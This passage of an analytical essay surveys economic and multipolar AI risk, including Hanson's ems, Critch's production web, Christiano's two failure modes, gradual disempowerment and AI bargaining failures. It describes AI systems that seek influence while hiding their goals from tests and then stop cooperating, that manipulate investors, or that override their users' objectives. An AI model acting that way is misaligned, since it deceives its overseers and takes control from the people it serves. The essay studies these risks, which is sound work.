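Bostrom reached similar conclusions in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter that compares human workers with horses. For a long time technology raised the demand for horses, because carriages and ploughs made them more productive. Then cars and tractors replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s.

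Katja Grace's reading group summarised the argument in *Superintelligence 17*. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are secure, human wages fall to around the price of the substitutes, possibly below what a person needs to live. Capital, which includes the AI systems, earns all the income. Unlike the horses that machines replaced, people can own capital, and those who own it become very rich.

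The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Grace quotes, expects machines to go on complementing human labour, and people who work well with them to grow rich and employ many others as something like personal servants. Grace answers that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run. The exception is work that customers want a human to do. In Hanson's growth model, if such work keeps a labour weight of only 0.05, human wages rise along with world output, and the economy still doubles every 27 months. Whether wages collapse therefore depends partly on how many people are willing and still able to pay extra for a human nurse or musician.

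Bostrom also worried about population growth. He had written earlier that average income can rise in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population (Bostrom 2009). Human populations grow slowly, but software can copy itself in minutes. If output doubles in a month while the number of minds doubles every week, each mind has about an eighth as much at the end of the month as at the start. Settling space would help only for a while, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outgrow it.

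The outcome depends on who pays for new minds. If each newcomer draws on a common pool, the groups that copy themselves most take a growing share of it, until everyone is poor. This need not happen if parents must endow their offspring from their own wealth. But a welfare system that guarantees every new mind an income is a common pool, so it could cause the poverty it was meant to prevent. Copying also creates a problem for democracy. If every mind can vote and reproduce, it is hard to stop a rich voter from buying an election by paying for a million copies.

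### Would human owners stay in charge?

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that owning the capital when the transition starts would not keep humans safe. Europe's landed aristocrats owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began, and they also controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence.

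Millidge's explanation is that the most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms. Aristocrats could not have bought a share of every firm, because many did not yet exist or needed little outside money. Landlords could take nearly all of a tenant farmer's surplus because they knew what a field would yield. They did not know what a factory would earn, so industrialists kept much of the gain.

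If the human share of wealth falls by even 1% each time the economy doubles, it halves after 69 doublings. That would take about a thousand years at today's pace, but less than six years if the economy doubles every month. Humans would still get richer, since their wealth would almost double each month too. Their wealth would stop growing only if their share halved with every doubling. Millidge likewise expects most people to live better during this period than they do now, while losing control of the economy.

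The aristocrats lost their position to other people, however, so the comparison mainly supports the claim that old owners lose to new ones. Humanity as a whole would lose only if AI systems came to hold or control wealth. Ems could do so openly if the law treated them as citizens. An AI system that is somebody's property could instead gain control of wealth by managing it for its owners. Millidge points out that shareholders already have little control over managers, who know the business far better, and he expects this to be worse when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their owners.

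### What agents keep for themselves

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the necessary cost of its services because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. For example, a steward collects an agency rent by secretly padding the estate's accounts.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson used this idea against Paul Christiano, who had argued that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals, and others that seek influence, could gradually take control from humans. Hanson read this as a prediction that agency failures would grow until people were worse off than if they had never used AI. He thought it more natural to expect that when agents do twice as much for us, both our gains and what the agents keep roughly double. Agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier or when agents can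 coordinate more easily. Economists have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. As an example, Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better by choosing stupid ministers.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined whether this research supports Hanson. They asked Christiano, who said his scenario did not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones, accumulate influence, and use it later. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent can overcharge, but they do not predict whether it will use what it gains to harm its employer.

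They also looked at the older fear that a very capable AI does something catastrophic that its owner never thought of. Nearly all the models exclude this possibility by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A small change to a model's assumptions can also change the best contract completely.

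Hanson replied in the comments that he had never called the literature strong evidence against large rents. He claimed that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. He added that one can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that models can be useful even when their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions, as with supply and demand.

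Hanson is right that nobody has shown that intelligence by itself increases agency rents. But the perfectly rational agents in principal-agent models usually face equally rational principals, and the worry about AI is that people would be less rational than the AI. The young monarch in his example also has courts, relatives and rival ministers to keep a clever regent in check. Stuart Armstrong made this objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. He argues that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that Hanson's case depends on institutions strong enough to stop them.

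Copying could raise or lower the rents. A thousand identical systems competing for one job should bid their rents away, as Hanson's ems do. But if they can coordinate, they may refuse to compete. Tests so far have looked for conflicts of interest without measuring rents. In an experiment described under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that shopping agents based on the early models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that delegate to each other, and argues that economists already have concepts for much of what AI researchers call scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals.

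Perfectly aligned AI systems would collect no rents, so they could not become wealthy in this way. Alignment would not protect human wages, however, because an obedient AI can replace a human accountant just as well as a disobedient AI can, and the income goes to the AI's owner.

### When competition preserves values

Another fear is that competition would change what the AI systems themselves care about. If anything that doesn't help a system survive and multiply holds it back, systems that drop it will outgrow those that keep it. Bostrom suggested, for example, that much human art serves to display wealth, which an audit could do more cheaply.

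Millidge argued against the bleakest version of this in a talk at a San Diego workshop on 3 December 2025. Plankton have competed ruthlessly for a very long time in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single perfect plankton has replaced the rest, because when one type becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses. Human values also came out of harsh competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Curiosity helps any learner explore. Millidge thinks societies of AI systems might develop similar values for similar reasons.

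He says this requires the parties to have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, decent communication, and memories long enough for reputations to form. The two laboratories in the earlier prisoner's dilemma show why memory matters. Suppose they meet repeatedly, and once one rushes, the other rushes in every later round. Rushing against a lab that tests gives a payoff of 4 instead of 3 in that round, but 2 instead of 3 in every later round. A lab therefore does better by testing if it expects more than one further round.

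The last condition is limited computing power. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because they can't work out every case in which stealing would benefit them. Millidge accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could calculate this each time, and would then have no values in the sense moral philosophers mean. AI systems might also be able to read each other's thoughts, which would make cheating impossible and many human virtues unnecessary. Or they might merge. If joining the largest merged mind became the best strategy for everyone, the result would be a singleton.

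Even if cooperation survives, it may not include people. A lab that cheats loses only because its rival can respond in later rounds. Humans who contribute no work and have no power to retaliate can't make cheating a losing strategy. Humans have cooperated with one another for millennia while treating most other animals very badly. Selection can explain why human values arose without giving any reason to expect them again, because a useful value need not take its human form. An AI that can plan its own experiments doesn't need to enjoy discovery, and one that cooperates because it benefits will stop when it no longer benefits. Companies keep contracts and guard their reputations, but few people would think a world containing only companies worth having.

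Millidge's better argument is that language models already understand human values well because people have written so much about them, which gives developers a starting point. Competition might still erode those values, and his main practical suggestion is to align as many of the competing systems as possible so that they can cooperate against the rest.

### Ems and trained systems

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the AI systems now on sale are built by training instead. Hanson expected emulation to come first. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, an estimate that now looks badly wrong.

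Most of Hanson's economics also applies to trained AI models. A trained model is as easy to copy as an em, and its developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies, so the wage formula applies to any job the model does as well as a person. The growth model does not require the machines to be emulations, but they must be able to do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, because jobs that only humans can do slow growth and support wages.

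Much of the book's social detail depends on ems being scanned from people. Hanson expects ems to be religious, hard-working and loyal to their "clan" of fellow copies because he starts from human psychology and asks which kinds of people would win the competition for work. He expects their values to stay recognisable because brains are too complicated to redesign. Ems might lose some interest in art or parenting but would keep most human traits. Caplan complained on Econlib that Hanson's reassurances backfire, since no parent is comforted to hear that near-subsistence wages are historically normal. One can at least reply that poor ems would be people of a sort and that Hanson expects most of them to find their lives worth living, though nobody knows whether the same would be true of a trained system.

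The difficulty of redesigning brains also helps keep Hanson's world multipolar. If engineers can make only small adjustments to an em, no project can leap far ahead by inventing a better mind. Developers of trained systems change their designs all the time, so *The Age of Em* gives little reason to expect a world of trained systems to stay multipolar.

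## Firms run by AI: the production web and gradual disempowerment

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagined an economy that runs on trained software, rather than on copies of people as Hanson's does. In Critch's scenario, described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, humanity dies out even though no single AI system seizes power.

### The production web

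In the story, several technology companies sell a software assistant for managers that reads a firm's accounts and messages, studies how its staff get along, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads to nearly every industry and in some firms replaces the chief executive.

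Automated firms strike deals faster than others, so they increasingly deal with each other. Before long, a group of them can keep going without outside supplies. The group consists of firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls it the production web. One of its firms adapts the management software to do engineering, including upgrades to the software itself. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers have left with very generous payoffs.

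Regulators can't oversee the firms effectively. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Courts do little to restrain the firms, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the firms' boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them happy.

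By the time everybody agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't, until no humans are left.

In a faster version, online organisations run by AI go from their first release to deals with almost every major company in 150 days. They give away houses, cars and yachts to quiet opposition. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid a conflict, the three agree to divide the planet into sectors, but they leave humans out of the deal.

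### Why removing one firm would not help

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and that friend catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

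Critch retells the production web with different actors. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports from the firms, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because slower producers lose business to faster ones. If a court closed the biggest firm in the web, its customers would go to the next biggest, which would have just as much reason to automate.

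Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, said that "agent-agnostic" refers to processes that are better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by particular firms. To predict the outcome, one would ask whether the market has monopolies or unions and whether firms are likely to capture their regulators.

Wars can work the same way. Suppose two countries deter each other by threatening annihilation, and a faulty sensor reports an attack. Critch thinks it makes little difference whether a machine retaliates automatically or a human officer believes the sensor and follows standing orders to retaliate. Better sensors would help, but so would a relationship that didn't depend on threats.

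The two kinds of remedy for the production web are therefore to give every AI system strong preferences against harming or sidelining people and to weaken the competitive pressure itself. Critch wants both, but he doesn't think all such processes are harmful. For example, competition between private regulators to control AI risks might keep safety rules up to date even as individual regulators come and go.

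His retellings change who does what, but the competitive pressure is equally strong in all of them, and the firms that automate most win quickly. Real firms can stay inefficient for decades if they are big enough, and customers or voters may turn against automation. A rule that applies to all firms could also stop a process that would survive the loss of any one of them.

### Christiano's two kinds of failure

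Two years earlier, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had described a similar loss of control in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error is a good way to find out which message will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because one can count the votes, but a bad way to find out whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

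A police force run by AI might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors might grow richer on paper and try to use the money to change the world, while their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking it has worked. For a while people would notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually this would become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI systems that are also trained on what is easy to measure. Countries that slowed their adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

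In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so tests may not reveal its goal. Such systems would be useful and harmless as long as this helped them gain influence. Then a war or a cyberattack might cause many automated systems to fail at once, and the influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because people could no longer recover. People could also lose control quietly, with generals discovering one day that the automated army ignored their order.

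Christiano and Critch describe much the same world, with many AI systems, rising wealth and no obvious moment to raise an alarm, but they differ about the cause. Christiano presented his two failures as the main problems that would arise if people failed to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In Critch's story, the main cause is competition.

They agree that the loss would be hard to reverse. In 2021, on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. People would have no other way to get the work done, the employees could stop any attempt to dismiss them, and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it.

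### Does the production web need misaligned systems?

In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the production web is an ordinary alignment failure spread over many firms. The story more or less supports their objection, because the firms' real objectives are whatever their training happened to produce.

Christiano argued that an aligned firm would also automate completely, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, including to keep them alive. In his view, competition explains why firms produce so much, but not why their owners never benefit. If oxygen ran short, AI systems working for people would put as much effort into securing it as the systems in the story put into building factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about what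 was coming.

One possible answer is that firms that spend nothing on people will outgrow firms that spend something on them. Christiano thinks this effect is far too slow. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, and wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested. The table shows how owners who reinvest less than average have fared by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

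| Fraction of income reinvested | Growth of the owner's wealth | Share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 100% |
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | about 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |

Christiano said that the owner who reinvests 95% would lose about half of their share. On these assumptions, the owner would lose only about a third, which supports his argument.

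But the bottom row shows that spending half of one's income would be very costly, and people now spend more than that. Americans consume roughly 70% of output. Starting from that share, if total human consumption stayed at today's level, the economy would have to grow 14-fold before consumption fell to 5% of output. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when ignoring human needs might still bring a real advantage.

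Critch's best reply was that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can reduce it. In his example, a board meets its AI chief executive often and corrects decisions it dislikes. Then rival firms stop holding such meetings to act faster, and the board decides to do the same. The AI warns that its decisions will now match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, so all the owners end up worse off even though the AI systems did what they asked. This is the same game as the one between the two laboratories, with supervision in place of testing.

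Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board happy while leading the board members towards their deaths is a central example of misalignment. In his view, a well-aligned system should know without being told that they want to live.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much supervision alignment requires. If an AI can predict what its owners would want, they lose little by leaving it alone. If it stays aligned only through frequent correction, and correction takes time, competition will push owners to correct it less, and it will become less aligned. Critch expected firms to deploy systems reliable enough to give their owners a competitive edge, even though humanity may need them to be much more reliable. He therefore wanted more research on how firms and states could bargain their way out of such races, a topic he considered neglected. Kosoy thought that people with aligned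 AI systems could leave that research to the systems.

Critch also suggested that the parts of each society devoted to production would coordinate well with each other because their goal is so simple. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that shares its best methods with a Chinese rival does worse than one that sells them, so the market should eliminate that kind of sharing. Critch replied that two monopolies might still charge each other less if both gained by it. They could, but so could two firms that cared about people. I would expect production-minded firms to need some special advantage in coordinating, and nobody in the exchange identified one.

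Carl Shulman made the strongest objection, which is that governments could agree to slow down. The United States, its allies and China have a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry, so only a few parties would have to agree. They already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would hear that they and everyone they knew were going to die. Shulman thought this made a deal more like avoiding nuclear war, which the great powers have managed so far, than like agreeing on the best climate policy.

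Christiano and Shulman have the better argument about extinction, because almost every owner wants to avoid it and would give up a great deal to do so. Their argument is weaker when the loss falls on other people or on a future the owners don't care much about. Critch quotes Katja Grace's example of an AI offering a man called Bob a choice that she sums up as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob gets what he wanted, so a warning would not have changed his mind.

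### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make an argument that does not depend on a particular story about firms. They say that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can function without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. It could disappear if AI replaces people bit by bit, even without a sudden jump in ability or an AI planning to take over.

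Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. People can therefore decide what the economy produces mostly because they earn money by working. If AI does the work, that income goes elsewhere, and producers serve whoever receives it. Taxes and rules may speed up the shift to AI, since an employer has to pay social contributions for a human and faces few equivalent costs for an AI. Expectations can speed it up too, because few people will train for years for a job they expect AI to take. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so a few years of good wages would not be much reassurance.

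Culture depends on people differently, because ideas and customs compete for followers, and a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This has limited how much harm an ideology can do before it runs out of supporters, though it has never prevented harmful ideologies. An ideology that AI systems wrote, spread and acted on would not have that limit.

The paper's example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Articles about Sydney went into the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out the same character in other companies' models. The paper describes this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines can reproduce it easily. The case is mild, though, and Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating.

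States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Historically, governments have had reason to educate their citizens and give them rights because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and citizens can revolt as a last resort. AI could replace the workers and the police, and better surveillance could stop a revolt before it started.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them. The effect isn't inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil income, which suggests that good institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and its army, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would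 survive if the state no longer needed people's work.

The loss of influence could be relative, with people richer than ever but deciding less and less, or absolute, with AI systems outbidding people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the absolute case as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can then no longer afford to live. It concludes that, because many agents contribute to this outcome and none intends it, much of the prevention must come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. The last step is also the easiest to prevent in principle, because people without jobs go hungry only if they own nothing and the state gives them nothing.

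### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three systems can influence each other in both directions, which complicates the idea that they can check each other. If AI makes the economy less responsive to people, the state can tax AI firms and share out the money, but firms can also influence the state. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both the law and public attitudes. A firm that replaces its staff with AI could likewise use the savings to lobby against taxes on AI, keep more of its profits as a result, and lobby again.

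A remedy for one problem can also create another. If the government taxes AI firms to pay every citizen an income, people will have money, but they will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If a later government cut the payments, people would not be able to pressure it by going on strike. Similarly, a state that can protect people from manipulative AI-made culture has great power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the state would help limit that power, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to whatever was distorting voters' opinions.

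This convincingly explains why no single remedy is safe, but it doesn't show that losses must build up, since the same links can spread improvements. Citizens who still have political power can use it to get a share of the economy, which in turn helps them keep that power. Whether the links spread losses or improvements may depend on how much influence people have when automation becomes widespread.

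*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this argument and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, pointing out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. But millions of people who had lost their jobs might riot or vote for parties that wanted to restrict AI, and either could interrupt that progress. In Kasirzadeh's argument, smaller harms weaken society until some event makes it collapse, so she does expect trouble along the way. A smooth decline is easier to imagine if people stay comfortable, so relative disempowerment may be the more likely kind.

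Nobody has a good way of estimating how likely these outcomes are. In the 2021 discussion, Critch gave at least a 10% chance that, this century, a race between cultures would lead people to give up control of AI until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues quote him in 2024 as giving a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. These figures are one researcher's judgements and aren't based on a model that others could check.

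### Would aligned assistants warn their owners?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power but sees little reason to think that everyone would, unless AI systems are misaligned. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. If alignment works, they will have truthful AI assistants, far smarter than themselves, that can warn them if they are heading for catastrophe. They would then have little apparent reason to keep competing, or to let their culture drift, until they lost power too. On this view, the likely danger is that a small group of humans ends up in control.

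One of the paper's authors replied that AI is mostly developed and deployed by companies and states, which have an interest in their own survival. An AI aligned with a ministry, for example, would serve the ministry. If such institutions are much less devoted to people than they seem, they could keep power after people have lost it. The critics and this author can both be right, because the critics have in mind AI that helps the person who asks, while the author has in mind AI that serves an institution.

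Defenders of the paper also doubt that a warning would be enough. An AI assistant might tell a citizen that only drastic political reform will help, but refuse to help organise it because the government has forbidden that. An owner might hear that a more powerful successor system has a 90% chance of being aligned, and adopt it because a competitor will. One such decision could be reasonable, but after seven in a row, the chance that every successor was aligned is only 48%.

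The critics seem right about the most powerful people. A president can ask the question and has the power to act on the answer. For everybody else the reply is stronger, because someone without power gains little from an accurate warning. The two positions are also closer than they look, because if a few dozen leaders in rival countries keep control while everyone else loses it, the outcome is still multipolar, and nearly all of humanity has become powerless even though every AI obeyed its principal.

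### Do shareholders and voters keep control?

Another objection is that people would keep their legal rights. They could own shares in the whole economy through index funds and vote for governments that tax AI. Ownership has the weaknesses that Millidge described, though truthful AI advisers could help by telling shareholders what their managers were doing.

The risk to voting is harder to dismiss. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is. But politicians already rely on lawyers and civil servants for this, and a good AI adviser could make the law easier for voters to understand. The greater danger is that a government might ignore an election result. Today it would need soldiers and police willing to go along. Automated forces that obeyed only the ruler would remove this obstacle,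 whereas forces built to obey the constitution might make a coup harder than it is now. Both kinds of forces would be aligned, but with different principals, so the choice of principal matters as much as the quality of the alignment.

### Measuring and slowing the loss

Kulveit and colleagues published a version of the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. Their evidence is historical examples and reasoning about incentives, so they propose ways to measure whether gradual disempowerment is happening. These include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of popular culture that people still create, and the complexity of new laws.

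Such figures would be useful, though some would be hard to interpret. If a chief executive follows an AI's advice 99 times out of 100, the AI may be running the company, or it may have learned exactly what the chief executive wants. Christiano's worry about measurement also applies, since a government that wanted to look accountable could pass shorter laws that were no easier to understand.

"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes ways to slow the loss of human influence, which include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. It also suggests AI delegates that could represent people's interests fast enough to keep up with the systems around them. The paper says that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process altogether, and that limits on AI's influence would probably serve mostly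 as stopgaps. Each limit gives up some of the value that AI could create, so firms have a reason to evade it and countries a reason not to adopt it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies could be those whose citizens have the least say.

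## Conflict between capable AI systems: why bargaining fails and how its costs could be cut

War destroys things that both sides want, so two parties that could foresee how a war would end should do better by agreeing to that result without fighting. Suppose two AI systems, working for different states, both want a mineral deposit worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each more than 35. Many divisions do, and one might expect very capable systems to find one.

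In 2021 Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing vast suffering, listed five reasons why such systems might fight anyway. He thought they made catastrophic conflict between AI systems more likely than many people concerned with the long-term future realize, though he acknowledged that some very smart people disagree.

### Five causes of conflict

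One cause, which Fearon also named, is private information about strength or resolve. If each AI in the example thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 70 − 15 = 55, and no division of 100 gives both 55. They could compare their evidence, but revealing it can destroy an advantage. For example, a state that reveals a flaw it has found in its rival's air defences gives the rival a chance to fix it. If the state only claims to have found a flaw, the rival has little reason to believe it, because a state that had found nothing would make the same claim.

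Fearon's other cause, the inability to make a credible promise, is also on Clifton's list. Suppose one state is building data centres that will raise its AI's chance of winning from 50% to 80% next year. For its rival, war is worth 50 − 15 = 35 now but will be worth only 20 − 15 = 5 next year. The growing state will then be able to impose a deal that gives its rival little more than 5. Unless the growing state can bind itself not to reopen an agreement made now, its rival does better to attack at once.

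Misread actions can start a war that nobody chose. Clifton mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. AI systems might retaliate too quickly for someone like Petrov to stop them. Imagine two systems that keep a truce in cyberspace, retaliate against any apparent attack, and each have a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm each day. The chance that at least one of them retaliates by mistake within a year is 52%.

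In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same and they crash. Two AI negotiators would have made similarly incompatible commitments if each had irrevocably instructed its subordinates to accept no less than 60 of the 100.

Finally, a system may not care about reaching a deal, or may want to harm the other side as an end in itself. Clifton drew on evolutionary research for several explanations of human spite. People who enjoy punishing may deter cheats, and people who will accept losses to hurt others show that they are dangerous to cross. Harming distant rivals can also improve a person's relative position, or their group's. He thought that training AI systems in competition with each other might create similar pressures.

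Clifton thinks all of these causes except the wish to harm could lead to catastrophe between AI systems that are aligned with their principals. But the wish to harm could too, because an AI that faithfully served a vengeful ruler would carry out the ruler's revenge. Greater intelligence should help with some of the causes, since more capable systems may be better at judging evidence and designing inspections. It may not help with incompatible commitments, which could become more common as systems get better at binding themselves to a course of action.

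### Commitment races

An AI might be able to commit itself in ways that people can't, for example by handing a negotiation to a successor that must follow fixed instructions which others can inspect. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in 2026, describes how this could go wrong. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. A system that learns of its rival's demand before locking in its own does best to accept 40%. But if both lock in their demands before either has seen the other's, the demands total 120% and neither successor can back down.

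Each system therefore has an incentive to commit first, and rushing makes a collision more likely. If verification takes an hour and each system commits at a random moment within a ten-hour period, the chance that they commit within an hour of each other is 19%. If both commit the same way within the first two hours, the chance is 75%. Rushing also leaves each system less time to learn the other's goals. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about this in *The "Commitment Races" Problem*, a 2019 post that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research in *Priority areas* (2020).

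DiGiovanni explains why a system might refuse the obvious remedy, which is to demand 60% unless its rival has made an incompatible demand. If the rival can see that the system will back down whenever their demands clash, the rival has a strong incentive to demand a great deal. Conditional promises therefore help these bargainers less than the two laboratories in the prisoner's dilemma, because both laboratories want the same agreement.

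### Different ideas of fairness

A shared rule of fairness could settle a bargaining dispute, but reasonable rules conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a lopsided version of the game Bach or Stravinsky.

| | Second picks Bach | Second picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

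A utilitarian rule, which maximises the total payoff, selects Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An egalitarian rule, which maximises the payoff of whoever gets less, selects Stravinsky. A third rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It selects a coin toss, which gives the friends 3 and 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. Two developers could each build an AI that follows a fair rule, one utilitarian and one egalitarian, and the two systems would go to different concerts and get nothing.

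In the ordinary version of the game, where the friends' positions are symmetric, every impartial rule recommends the coin toss. Impartial rules also exclude some outcomes. For example, none favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10. Fair-minded parties can therefore disagree only when their positions are asymmetric and more than one outcome is defensible. Many real negotiations are like this, including those over who should pay for cutting carbon emissions.

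Systems that agree about what is fair can still disagree about facts. Clifton pointed out that an AI needs some initial assumptions about how determined other parties are, and that observing their behaviour may not correct these assumptions, because both people and machines try to hide their determination when they bargain. An AI that mistakes a real threat for a bluff will ignore it, and the other side may then carry it out. He suggested that systems should agree on an explicit model of their situation, including these initial assumptions, before they negotiate. This would give developers something definite to coordinate on, though he accepted that it would not prevent incompatible demands.

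### Agents that cooperate only with their training partners

Stastny and colleagues also tested whether agents that have learned to cooperate can do so with agents they had not trained with. They used an algorithm called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). When a LOLA agent improves its strategy, it accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other player learns, whereas an ordinary learning agent treats the other player's strategy as fixed.

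LOLA had done well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. They averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 each player gets when both always cooperate. Agents that ignored each other's learning averaged −1.98, close to the −2 each gets when both always betray.

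Stastny and colleagues trained many pairs of LOLA agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and on a repeated version of the lopsided game above. They then compared self-play, in which each agent played the partner it had trained with, with cross-play, in which it played an agent from a separate training run. Cross-play represents what would happen if two companies trained their systems separately and deployed them without consulting each other.

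In the prisoner's dilemma, all the pairs still cooperated in cross-play. In Bach or Stravinsky, agents did well with their own partners, but some pairs had settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky. When agents from pairs with different preferences met, they often kept choosing different concerts and got much less than they would have by attending either one together.

Another algorithm had the same trouble. Its agents followed an explicit rule of fairness and punished players who departed from it. They collected coins on a grid. Both players had to step on some coins together, and these coins benefited one player more than the other. Other coins could go to only one player. The utilitarian rule was to take only the joint coins. A rule that penalised inequality let the disadvantaged player occasionally take one of its own coins, and a utilitarian partner sometimes mistook this for cheating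 and punished it.

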